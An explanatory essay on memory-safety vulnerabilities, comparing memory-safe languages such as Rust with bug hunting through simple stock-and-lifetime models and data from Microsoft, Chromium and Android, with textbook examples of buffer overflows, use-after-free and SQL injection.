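# Memory-safe languages and bug hunting as ways to reduce software vulnerabilities, and the comparison with AI training

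## Memory errors, memory-safe languages and bug hunting

A software vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker do something the program's owner did not permit, such as read another person's files or run code on a stranger's phone. Many of the most serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes memory it should not. Programmers wrote most of today's operating systems and browsers in C and C++, fast languages that leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, have rules that prevent memory errors except in marked sections of code.

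Software makers have spent decades finding these errors one at a time, and in 2026 AI systems began finding bugs in large numbers. Makers can draw on years of published data when deciding whether to keep hunting for bugs or switch to a memory-safe language. Some people who work on AI safety compare changing how a company trains an AI model to changing the language, and probing the model's outputs for bad behaviour to hunting for bugs.

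A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers didn't intend. Most bugs don't affect security. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack, such as a file, message or web page that triggers the vulnerability and benefits the attacker. Miller (2020), a Microsoft engineer, found that most of the vulnerabilities the company fixed from 2006 to 2019 had no known exploit in the wild.

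A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the catalogue as a voluntary international effort in which authorised organisations issue the CVE numbers. The program's *Terminology* defines each number as referring to one specific vulnerability, though in practice one entry can cover a single bug or many. The catalogue grew by a record 48,185 entries in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), and forecasters expect around 66,000 for 2026. The total counts what organisations publish, so it can jump even when the software hasn't changed. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the early-2026 overshoot of the forecast to two organisations that had scaled up their reporting.

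### How a memory error becomes an attack

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells that holds both the program's instructions and the data it works on. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a standard list of programming weaknesses, gives a minimal example of an out-of-bounds write, in which a program reserves room for three numbers, in positions 0, 1 and 2, and then stores a fourth in position 3. C doesn't check whether that position is within the reserved space, so the fourth number overwrites whatever is stored next.

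What comes next can matter a great deal. Educated Guesswork's *Fantastic memory issues and how to fix them*, a blog post for lay readers, works through this C function, which reads a line of text and prints it back:

```c
void read_print() {
    char temp[8];    // room for 8 characters
    gets(temp);      // copy in whatever the user types
    puts(temp);      // print it
}
```

The function `gets` receives the address of `temp` but not its length, so it keeps copying until the line ends. The computer stores the location where it should resume after `read_print` finishes, called the return address, in an area of memory called the stack. In a simplified layout, the return address fills the eight bytes just after `temp`. If the user types "hello", the text fits in `temp`. If the user types "hello world!", the first eight characters fill `temp` and the last four, "rld!", overwrite half of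 the return address. When `read_print` ends, the processor jumps to a meaningless location and the program probably crashes.

An attacker sends sixteen bytes instead, choosing the last eight to form the address of instructions they have placed in memory, perhaps inside the same input. The processor jumps to that address and runs the instructions. If the input came over a network, the attacker now controls a program on someone else's machine. Modern systems block the simplest version of this attack by marking data memory as non-executable. Attackers adapted by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, according to guidance that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote with allied governments.

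A use-after-free involves the heap, the area from which a program requests blocks of memory while it runs. In C the programmer requests a block with `malloc` and must release it with `free`. Suppose a program does this:

```c
char *note = malloc(64);               // request 64 bytes
free(note);                            // release them
struct button *b = malloc(sizeof *b);  // may receive the same bytes
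b->on_click = open_menu;               // address of code to run on a click
memcpy(note, input, 64);               // old pointer, now writing over b
b->on_click();                         // jumps to an address from the input
```

After the second line, `note` still holds the address of the released block. The allocator, the part of the program's runtime that hands out memory, can reuse that block for the button. When the program later copies outside input through `note`, it overwrites the button's record of which code to run. MITRE's *CWE-416* describes how an attacker can take control this way, by replacing a code address in an object that occupies the reused block.

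In real programs, those six lines don't appear in a row. The release and the later use can be far apart, and the link between them may be hard to see. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) gives an example from its Edge browser. The code took a pointer to a buffer belonging to a JavaScript object, then converted another variable to an integer. That conversion could run JavaScript supplied by the web page, which could free the buffer. Edge then kept using the stale pointer. In a second Edge bug, the programmer correctly checked that a string would fit before copying it, but a step between the check and the copy could change the string's length. Testing and automated analysis had missed both bugs. Experienced programmers can make these errors too. One of Miller's examples is a memory error that he himself introduced into the Windows kernel in 2016, which another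 researcher found and which was catalogued as a 2019 CVE.

Errors that only read memory are less dramatic than those that write to it, but they can leak secrets. Heartbleed was an out-of-bounds read, while the Slammer and WannaCry worms used out-of-bounds writes, according to *What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, an explainer based on a blog post by Alex Gaynor.

### How a safe language stops both

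A memory-safe language prevents out-of-bounds access with a simple check. It stores the length of each list along with the list and compares every requested position against it. *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*, a chapter of Rust's official textbook, shows a program that tries to read position 99 of a three-item list and stops with an error message. The equivalent C program might return whatever is in memory at that position. An attacker who can cause such crashes at will can still keep a service offline, but cannot reach the neighbouring memory this way.

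Use-after-free is harder to rule out. Most safe languages prevent it with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and releases memory once nothing refers to it. Programmers never release memory themselves, so they cannot release it too early. The collector adds work at times the programmer does not choose, and Microsoft's *Why Rust for safe systems programming* (2019) gives that unpredictability as the reason such languages are poorly suited to operating-system kernels. This is a large part of why C and C++ remained in use for so long in the software where memory errors do the most damage.

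Rust has no garbage collector and relies instead on its compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks certain rules. Rust's *What Is Ownership?* lists three of them: every value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and when the owner goes out of scope (roughly, when the block of code that declared it ends), the program releases the value's memory. If `s1` owns a piece of text and the programmer writes `let s2 = s1;`, ownership moves to `s2`, and any later use of `s1` is a compile error. Without that rule, both variables would point to the same memory and the program would release it twice, a memory error called a double free.

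Passing ownership back and forth would be tedious, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference. Under the rules in Rust's *References and Borrowing*, at any moment a value can have either one reference that allows changes or any number that only allow reading, and no reference may outlive the value it points to. A short example from Rust's guide to low-level programming shows these rules at work:

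```rust
let mut data = vec![1, 2, 3];
let x = &data[0];      // a read-only reference to the first item
data.push(4);          // may move the whole list to a new place
println!("{}", x);     // x would point to released memory
```

Adding a fourth item can force the program to move the list to a larger block of memory and release the old one. `x` would then point to released memory, much like the pointer in Edge. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent code, but Rust's compiler rejects it because `push` needs write access to the list while `x` is still being used to read from it. The compiler does not have to work out whether this `push` would actually move the list.

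The same rule excludes data races, in which two threads (parts of a program running at the same time) use one memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Microsoft's example is a bug in the code that carries messages from a virtual machine to its host. While one handler was changing a memory address and a set of sizes, another could use the new address with the old sizes, causing an out-of-bounds write.

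The ownership rules don't slow the finished program down, but programmers have to learn them and rewrite code that the compiler rejects. Some of that code is correct, because the compiler rejects anything it cannot verify. For example, splitting a list into two halves and allowing changes to both at once is harmless because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler rejects it because it treats them as two changeable references to the same list.

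For such cases, and for work that touches hardware or calls C code, Rust has the keyword `unsafe`. Inside a block with that label, as Rust's textbook lists them, five further actions become available:

- following a raw pointer, a plain memory address for which the compiler guarantees nothing
- calling a function that is itself marked unsafe, which includes most functions written in C
- reading or changing a global variable that can change
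- implementing an unsafe trait, a kind of interface that comes with promises the compiler cannot check
- reading the fields of a union, in which several types of data share the same bytes

Inside the block, the compiler still enforces its other checks, including the borrowing rules for ordinary references, but the programmer is responsible for the safety of the five actions. Programmers usually wrap a small unsafe block in an ordinary function that makes misuse impossible. For example, the Rust standard library's function for splitting lists checks that the split point lies within the list before it uses raw pointers. Programmers must ensure that their unsafe code is "sound", which Rust's reference manual defines as meaning that no safe code that uses it can trigger a memory error or other undefined behaviour. Security reviewers can also use the unsafe label to find where to look, which Microsoft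 counted among its reasons for favouring Rust.

The guarantee covers little besides memory. Rust's guide to unsafe code jokingly lists deleting the production database among the things that count as safe in Rust.

### Looking for bugs in code that exists

All bug-hunting methods start after someone has written the mistake. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, some random and some built by an algorithm, and saves the ones that make the program misbehave. Each saved input is a repeatable test case, which makes the bug much easier to diagnose. Fuzzing can't find bugs in code that its inputs never reach.

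Many memory errors do not cause a crash. A program that reads one cell too far usually gets a wrong number and carries on. A sanitizer, such as AddressSanitizer for C and C++, adds checks during compilation that report a bad access as soon as it happens. Sanitizers slow the program, and they point to the bad access, which may be far from the original mistake. They also detect an error only when an input reaches the faulty code, so developers usually run them with a fuzzer.

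A bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a vulnerability to the software's maker instead of selling or using it. In 2019 Apple offered a $1 million bounty for an iPhone exploit that required no click from the victim, according to TechTarget's *Latest news from the Black Hat 2019 conference* (2019).

In AI code review, a language model reads the source code and reports places that look wrong. More elaborate systems also have the model write an input that should trigger the suspected bug, run the program on it, and drop the report if the bug doesn't appear. A model can examine code that no fuzzer has reached and find flaws that never cause a crash, such as a missing permission check. But if the system doesn't run the program to test its reports, developers have to separate the real bugs from plausible false ones by hand.

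### The 70% figure

In July 2019, the Microsoft team that handles vulnerability reports wrote in *A proactive approach to more secure code* that about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigned a CVE each year were memory errors. CISA dates the data to 2006–2018. The share barely changed over that period, even though Microsoft had trained its developers, reviewed and fuzzed its code, and changed its compilers. The company concluded that it should stop developers from introducing the errors.

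Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found nearly the same figure. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015, all of which affected the version that ordinary users run. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those, or about a third of the total, were use-after-free.

These figures date from when both companies' code was overwhelmingly C and C++, before either had much Rust in its products. They are also shares, so a steady 70% is consistent with either a rising or a falling total number of vulnerabilities. Fuzzers and sanitizers are especially good at catching memory errors, which raises the share of memory errors among the flaws defenders find. Another figure CISA collected partly addresses this bias. Google's Project Zero team found that memory errors made up 67% of the zero-days of 2021, meaning flaws that attackers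 used before the maker had a fix. Attackers selected those flaws, although they use fuzzers too.

Microsoft reasoned that most of that 70% would not have existed if its software had been written in Rust. That is plausible, but it leaves open what to do with the many millions of lines of C and C++ already in use. Software makers have responded in three ways. Prevention by construction means writing code in a language that makes memory errors impossible or very hard to write. Hardening keeps the C++ and adds protections such as hardened allocators, which turn many memory errors into crashes or harmless events. Bug hunting means finding and fixing individual flaws, ideally before an attacker finds them.

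## How the number of vulnerabilities in a program rises and falls

Prevention through a memory-safe language reduces the number of vulnerabilities that programmers add, and bug hunting shortens the time each one stays in the program. Hardening makes some flaws impossible to exploit, so they no longer count as vulnerabilities.

A simple model needs three quantities. The introduction rate, I, is the number of new vulnerabilities that programmers add to a code base each year. The latent stock, N, is the number in shipped code that nobody has yet found and fixed. The mean lifetime, L, is the average time from a vulnerability's introduction to its fix. If searchers are equally likely to find any of the vulnerabilities, and they search equally hard every year, they find and fix N/L of them a year. The stock then changes at the rate

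dN/dt = I − N/L

The number of vulnerabilities levels off at N = I × L, when as many are found each year as are introduced. The model is only an illustration, and no real code base follows it exactly.

Suppose a company's programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a year to a program, and each lasts 2.5 years on average before someone finds it. The total settles at 250, with 100 found each year. If the company halves the number added each year, the total gradually falls to 125 and discoveries to 50 a year. If it doubles its search effort instead, the average lifetime falls to 1.25 years. The total again falls to 125, but discoveries first jump to 200 a year, because the total hasn't fallen yet, and then return to 100. A hardening measure that makes half of all flaws, old and new, unexploitable cuts the total to 125 and discoveries to 50 a year as soon as users install it.

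| Years after the change | Introduction halved: stock / finds per year | Search doubled: stock / finds per year | Half of all flaws disarmed: stock / finds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 / 100 | 250 / 200 | 125 / 50 |
| 1 | 209 / 84 | 181 / 145 | 125 / 50 |
| 2 | 181 / 72 | 150 / 120 | 125 / 50 |
| 5 | 142 / 57 | 127 / 102 | 125 / 50 |
| 10 | 127 / 51 | 125 / 100 | 125 / 50 |

In the long run, the number of vulnerabilities found each year roughly matches the number programmers introduce, however hard anyone searches. If a company doubled its search effort, its yearly count would rise for a couple of years and then return to its earlier level. Its users could still be safer, because their software would contain half as many undiscovered flaws.

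The gain lasts only as long as the company keeps up the larger search. If it later cuts the search back to the old level, finds fall immediately to 50 a year, which can look like an improvement even though the stock has started climbing back to 250. The approaches can also be combined. Halving introductions and doubling the search reduces the stock to about 62.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses nearly the same equation to study AI-accelerated discovery. Older models often assumed a fixed number of flaws that searchers could eventually exhaust, which suits a product that has stopped changing. In Faghani's model, developers add flaws as they ship new code, so after a burst, discovery slows to a steady rate that depends on how fast new flaws arrive.

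He also separates finding vulnerabilities from fixing them. Each one found joins a queue that developers can clear only at a limited rate. If developers in the example above can fix at most 120 vulnerabilities a year, doubling the search leaves about 60 known but unfixed vulnerabilities after two years, and the queue takes roughly six years to clear.

### Why older code has fewer flaws

If programmers add 100 vulnerabilities at the same time and the mean lifetime L is 2.5 years, people find about a third of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, leaving 67 after one year, 45 after two and 14 after five. The fraction remaining after t years is e^(−t/L), as in radioactive decay, and the half-life is 0.69 × L, or about 1.7 years here.

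Five-year-old code therefore has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, if both started with the same number per line. If the mean lifetime is about 4.1 years, 30 of the 100 vulnerabilities remain after five years and the ratio is 3.4. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) gives both ratios, using the shorter lifetime from Android and Chromium and the longer one from an academic study of open-source projects.

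Google concluded that developers should concentrate on writing new code in safe languages, because rewriting old code brings less benefit the older the code is. Rebert (2026), an engineer on Google's memory-safety work, used the same argument in the talk *Memory Safety at Scale*, putting the half-life of vulnerabilities first among three forces that affect how long the industry's move to memory safety will take.

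Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) reported that about half of the memory errors found in Android were less than a year old, counting from when programmers introduced them. That is a larger share than the simple model predicts. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, a third of the errors found would be less than a year old, or 40% if the code base doubles every six years and so contains a lot of young code.

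### How long vulnerabilities last in open-source code

The academic study *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) covers 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++: the Linux kernel, Firefox, Chromium, Wireshark, PHP, FFmpeg, OpenSSL, the Apache web server, tcpdump, QEMU and PostgreSQL. The researchers linked 5,914 CVEs, about half of all those listed for these projects, to the code changes that fixed them.

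It is easy to date a fix, because projects record every change in a version-control system such as git, but much harder to date the mistake it corrects. The researchers took the lines that each fix removed, along with certain lines next to the ones it added, and used git to find the earlier change that had last touched each line. They then averaged the dates of those earlier changes, giving more weight to the ones that came up more often, and used the average as the date the mistake was introduced.

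The researchers tested this on 1,171 vulnerabilities in Linux, Chromium and the Apache server whose origins other people had already traced. The estimates were on average 117 days too long, compared with a true mean of 1,248 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so the researchers reported averages only for groups of at least 20.

Across all the projects, the mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years, and the median was 1,078 days. The means ranged from 758 days for Chromium to 3,169 for tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The mean was 1,339 days for Firefox, 1,733 for Linux and 2,602 for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code-hosting company GitHub, gives a similar figure of 218 weeks before disclosure, though its method probably overstates the time.

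An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, a range that covers 98% of the data, and it fitted better than the alternatives the researchers tried. This is the main empirical support for the half-life argument. Google cited the study as confirming a stronger claim, that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. But half of the vulnerabilities had been in the code for almost three years or longer when developers fixed them, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

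The average lifetime also rose by about 43 days with each year of fixes. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that programmers were adding flaws at least about as fast as they fixed them, while the code as a whole got older, than that they were adding fewer new flaws. Fewer new flaws would have meant that old ones made up more of what was left to find, but that should have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed exponential. They did see some signs of maturity. In Chromium, the gap between the average age of all code and the average lifetime of vulnerabilities widened over time, which suggests that parts of the old code had stopped producing vulnerabilities.

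Open-source projects began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016. The researchers also expected this to affect the lifetimes of memory errors, which would rise briefly as fuzzers found old errors, then fall as they caught new ones quickly. But in the Linux kernel, memory errors followed the same trend as other vulnerabilities.

One reason may be that new fuzzing tools kept reaching code that earlier tools had missed. A researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team's tool then found more. Another reason is that most bugs fuzzers find in the kernel never get a CVE, so the study couldn't count them.

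### Google's simulation

Google's 2024 post simulates a program whose developers gradually switch to safe languages for new code and leave the old code alone apart from bug fixes. The code base doubles every six years, vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, and the switch takes ten years, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. By the final year the program contains more unsafe code than at the start, yet the number of memory errors has dropped sharply.

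A rougher version that can be worked out by hand shows why. In this version, a straight line replaces the S-curve, so the share of new code in unsafe languages falls by ten percentage points a year, from 100% to zero. Memory errors are assumed to arise only in unsafe code, in proportion to how much of it programmers write, and to start at 100 a year. The stock starts at 194 instead of 250 because it lags behind the introduction rate in a growing code base.

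| Year | New memory errors per year | Unsafe code (start = 100) | Latent memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 194 |
| 5 | 89 | 157 | 235 |
| 10 | 0 | 188 | 119 |

For the first few years, growth in the code base nearly offsets the switch to memory-safe languages, and the number of latent memory errors rises. Then developers introduce fewer new memory errors while people keep finding the old ones. By year ten, the program has 88% more unsafe code than at the start but 39% fewer latent memory errors. Most of the unsafe code is at least five years old by then, and people have already fixed most of its original errors. If developers had kept writing everything in unsafe languages, the number of latent memory errors would have reached about 616.

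The result depends heavily on the mean lifetime. If it were 4.1 years instead of 2.5, the stock in year ten would be only 14% below its starting level, because people would take longer to clear the old errors. Android's actual record followed the trend Google's simulation predicted, with memory errors falling below 20% of its vulnerabilities in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

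### Where real software departs from the model

The model assumes that every bug is equally likely to be discovered. Alexopoulos and colleagues found some support for this within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, where the lifetimes of memory errors did not differ significantly from those of other types of vulnerability.

Data on ordinary bugs show a less regular pattern. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) traced about 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, few of them catalogued as vulnerabilities. Race conditions, which appear only when events happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average, while errors involving null pointers lasted 2.2. Bugs in the code for CAN bus, a network used in cars, lasted 4.2 years, compared with 1.1 for bugs in BPF, a part of the kernel that fuzzers cover well.

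Overall, bugs lasted a mean of 2.1 years and a median of only 0.7, and Qu found that 4.2% lasted at least ten years. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of about 1.5 years, and fewer than 1% of bugs would last ten years. Many bugs are therefore easy to find, and a minority are very hard.

Böhme and Falk found similar results in *Fuzzing*, when they ran fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs. Twice as many machines could find the known bugs in half the time, but finding each additional new bug within the same time might require doubling the machines again. Doubling the search effort may therefore reduce the mean lifetime by much less than the half assumed in the worked example.

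Some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, which affects how fast the stock can shrink but not the long-run totals. As long as people eventually find every vulnerability, yearly finds still settle at I and the stock at I × L. Suppose that of the 100 vulnerabilities added each year, 80 are easy to find and last one year on average, while 20 are hard to find and last 8.5. The mean lifetime is still 2.5 years and the stock is still 250, but 170 of those are the hard ones. If programmers stopped adding vulnerabilities, about 95 would remain after five years, compared with 34 if all were equally hard to find.

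Another assumption is that search effort stays steady, which did not hold in 2026. In *SoK*, a review of public vulnerability records, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new CVE entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among bugs whose code they could date, severe ones at least ten years old were being found at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate by autumn.

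Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides a sharper test by studying Project Glasswing, which gave selected large US firms early access to an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Those firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. A sudden drop in L would produce such a jump. The number of vulnerabilities found should then fall back to the rate at which new ones are introduced, but the overall CVE count was still rising in October. Mosk could observe only disclosures, so he could not measure how many flaws remain.

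Search effort can also vary with the age of the code. If people mostly search recent changes, they will find few flaws in old code even if it has many. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this objection but doubted that people search old and very old code very differently. Qu suspects that old, stable code in the kernel's networking system has fewer active reviewers, which would help explain why some bugs there lasted nearly two decades.

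Finally, researchers can measure lifetimes only for bugs that somebody found. A bug from 2022 cannot yet have a ten-year lifetime, so recent bugs look short-lived until those that take longer to find are discovered. Growth in the code base also makes lifetimes look shorter. If the code doubled every six years, the bugs found would average 1.9 years old even if the true mean lifetime were 2.5 years, because young bugs outnumber old ones.

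The choice of records matters too. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a Chromium mailing list post named after the study, danakj (2024) suggested repeating the work with all of Chrome's security bugs instead of only those with CVEs, partly to learn more about fuzzers. Chrome's records don't show when a bug first appeared, so this would need a similar method of estimating dates.

Vulnerabilities that nobody ever finds are the hardest to account for. If searchers never find 10 of the 100 vulnerabilities added each year, yearly finds settle at 90 and the measured lifetime can stay at 2.5 years. The total number remaining still grows by 10 a year, but the records don't include that growth.

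## The case for writing new code in a safe language

A memory-safe language prevents even the memory errors that nobody would ever have found. Google has made the fullest case for relying on this, mainly through Jeff Vander Stoep of the Android team, Alex Rebert, and Christoph Kern, a security engineer who calls the general method "safe coding". They recommend that developers write new code in a safe language and mostly leave the old C++ alone, because its flaws dwindle as people find and fix them.

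### Four generations of defence

Google's 2024 post on Android sorts the industry's responses to memory errors into four generations. The first was patching, in which software makers released a fix only after someone reported or exploited a flaw. Users remained exposed to every flaw that nobody had reported yet.

The second was mitigation, which makes memory errors harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a secret value that the program stores next to a return address and checks before jumping there. An overflow like the one in `read_print` would change the value, and the program would stop. Rebert and Kern (2024) say in *Secure by Design* that a mitigation usually adds a low single-digit percentage to a program's running time, and that attackers regularly bypass mitigations. A good bypass works with many bugs, so it can be worth more to an attacker than any one vulnerability.

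The third generation used fuzzers and sanitizers, many of them built by Google, to discover bugs. In 2023 attackers were exploiting a flaw in the code that decodes WebP images. Fuzzers had run 97.55% of the code in the relevant file without triggering the flaw, because running a line of code doesn't reveal an error that appears only with certain unusual inputs. Also, finding bugs helps only if someone fixes them. Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel had found more than 5,000 bugs by 2024, but hundreds were open at any time, and that number had been growing since 2017.

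Prevention is the fourth generation. Google still uses the other three, but Rebert and Kern argue that those three can't reduce memory errors to a tolerable level. Their main evidence is that memory errors still made up about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs after decades of work. On Google's servers, where much of the code is in safe languages such as Go and Java, the share was only 16–29%. But a steady 70% share shows only that the first three generations didn't reduce memory errors any faster than other flaws.

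Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, gives a more basic reason to expect them to fall short. He calls an operation "risky" if it is safe only when some condition holds, such as a list position lying within the list. C and C++ programs contain enormous numbers of these operations, and the code that determines whether the condition holds may be in a distant part of the program. Even careful programmers get some of them wrong. This C fragment, adapted from one of Kern's examples, reads from a list of 42 items:

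```c
int i = base + offset;     // both are known to be zero or more
if (i < 0) return -1;      // the compiler may delete this check
if (i >= 42) return -1;
return list[i];
```

If `base` is the largest number that an `int` can hold, adding 2 to it typically wraps around to a negative number. The programmer checks for this. But the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption, the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative, and the check looks redundant. Kern found that gcc, a widely used C compiler, deletes the check, and the finished program reads memory far outside the list.

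Kern recommends keeping risky operations out of ordinary code. Experts wrap each operation in a small module that is safe however other programmers call it, and the compiler rejects any direct use elsewhere. Rust's lists work this way, checking that an index is in bounds just before the unsafe memory access. A reviewer can then judge each module without understanding the whole program.

### How Google removed two kinds of web vulnerability

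Google first used this method on a different problem. Many web applications keep their data in a database and request it with commands in a language called SQL. A programmer might write either of these lines to look up a customer's orders:

```go
db.Query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = " + id)
db.Query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", id)
```

The first line inserts the user's text directly into the command. A user who types `7 OR 1=1` receives every customer's orders, because the database treats `OR 1=1` as part of the command and 1 always equals 1. This attack is called SQL injection. The second line sends the user's text separately, as a value to look up, so the database never runs it as a command.

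Developers have long known about the second form, but some still write the first by mistake. In 2013 Google began changing its database functions to accept only a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, instead of ordinary text. Programmers can build this type only from text in the program's own source code, so the first form doesn't compile. A determined programmer could still get around the rule, for instance by rebuilding a user's text one character at a time from approved letters. Kern accepts this because the method is meant to protect well-meaning developers from mistakes.

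Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a similar flaw in web pages. If a site copies a visitor's comment into a page without cleaning it, a script in the comment can run in other visitors' browsers and act on their accounts. Google built frameworks that clean such text automatically, and it blocked developers from using the unsafe functions without an expert's approval.

According to Rebert and Kern, a web application like Gmail often had a few dozen XSS vulnerabilities a year before 2012. After Google reworked the code, the number fell to nearly zero. Google's 2024 overview of its secure-by-design work reports that hundreds of applications built on the safe frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the previous three years. Google Photos, which has used such frameworks from the start, had never had one. Google had seen no SQL injection vulnerabilities in a decade across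 the hundreds of applications that use its main databases.

These figures count reports, so they could miss flaws that nobody noticed, though outsiders were certainly looking for XSS, which was the most commonly reported type of vulnerability on several popular bounty platforms. A stronger objection is that Google also turned on defences in users' browsers that block many injected scripts, so the results are probably not due to the safe frameworks alone.

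Google had advantages in preventing XSS that it lacks with memory errors. Most of its large web services share one code repository, where it could restrict the old functions and use automated tools to convert existing code. It cut XSS in its core products by 90% over a decade, partly by retrofitting older applications. Memory access is much harder to retrofit because nearly every line of a C++ program may depend on it. Rebert and Kern saw no realistic way to make C++ fully memory-safe. They also thought that rewriting Google's hundreds of millions of lines of C++ would probably remain impractical, which left the option of writing new code in a safe language.

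### Android's record from 2019 to 2025

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. In Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Vander Stoep reported that Android 13 was the first release in which most of the new code was in a safe language. Rust made up only about 21% of the new native code, which also includes C and C++, so Java and Kotlin accounted for much of the shift. By 2025, Google's own developers were adding slightly more lines of Rust than of C++ to Android, net of deletions.

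| Year | Memory errors | Share of Android's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | under 20% |

Google attributed the 2023 rise to an unusually high number of vulnerability reports that year. The 2024 figure is a projection from the 27 memory errors listed by September. Vander Stoep published the 2025 share in November 2025, but Android allows 90 days for patches, so most of the year's fixes were already known.

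The 2019 and 2022 counts cover high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in Android's monthly security bulletins, whether Google's staff or outsiders reported them. The 2025 share covers changes to the Android platform by Google and outside open-source projects, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust.

Google achieved this without replacing the old code. It said its aim was to move new development to safe languages, and in 2024 most of Android's code was still in unsafe ones. The fall was steeper than Google's simulation had predicted. Google suggested that the difference might be due to its work over the same years to make the C++ safer, which included adding a hardened allocator and expanding its fuzzing. But it pointed out that other projects with similar tools had not seen such a change.

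The bulletins listed a steady total of around 20 vulnerabilities a month from 2019 to 2022, even as memory errors fell by more than half. The counts and shares imply that other vulnerabilities roughly doubled, from about 70 a year to about 150. By 2024 the implied total for the year had dropped to about 150, of which 114 were not memory errors. Monthly totals have since risen far above those levels. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 200 fixes in a single month.

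Google responds that the vulnerabilities it eliminated were the most dangerous ones. In 2022, memory errors made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins but 86% of those rated critical and 89% of those attackers could exploit remotely. A flaw in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, and only to an app already on the phone. A memory error can let an attacker run code with all the powers of the program containing the error, then attack other programs from there.

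Google assigns the severity ratings itself, and it may rate memory errors harshly because of what they could allow an attacker to do. Its figures on actual attacks don't depend on those ratings. Memory errors accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited over the preceding few years. Replacing a memory error with a permission flaw therefore seems to leave users safer, even if the total number of vulnerabilities stays the same.

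Google attributed the large number of other flaws to Android's Java code. Most of the functions that apps can call in Android are in Java, so apps have plenty of opportunity to exploit mistakes in that code. Those mistakes are largely logic errors, which memory safety doesn't prevent.

### How much safer Android's Rust is than its C++

Comparing flaws per line in each language gives more direct evidence than falling counts across a whole operating system, which can have many causes. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Vander Stoep counted one memory error that could have been a vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. It was a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before release. He put the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines, and described the difference as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

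One error is a small sample, but if memory errors occur independently at a constant average rate, finding one in 5 million lines gives a 95% range of about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even at the top of that range, the rate for C and C++ is about 900 times higher, so chance alone can't explain the gap.

However, people have had much longer to find flaws in the old C++ than in the Rust, which also skews the comparison. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust at the end of 2022. Suppose that developers added those lines steadily from the start of 2021 and the other 3.5 million steadily over the next three years. If memory errors last 2.5 years on average, people would have found about half of the memory errors in the Rust code by November 2025. If they last 4.1 years on average, people would have found a little under 40%. Correcting for the age of the code therefore raises Rust's rate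 by a factor of two to three.

The figure for C and C++ is also probably too high for typical code. Google reported in 2022 that many Android components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC (short-range wireless), had more than one vulnerability per thousand lines. Bugs in these components are unusually easy to attack because the components process data from strangers. Some of the Rust code also does sensitive work, such as managing encryption keys, but Google's 2022 line count included open-source libraries that Android's Rust components depend on. Earlier users of those libraries may have already found some of their bugs.

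Even if typical C++ has only a tenth of the density Google gave, Rust's density is at the top of its statistical range, and the larger correction for age applies, Rust would still have about 35 times fewer memory errors per line. Less thorough searching could explain that whole gap only if people had searched Rust about 35 times less thoroughly than C++ of the same age. Researchers may well prefer to look where they expect to find more errors, but a difference that large seems unlikely. The 1,000-fold figure is uncertain, but the reduction is clearly large.

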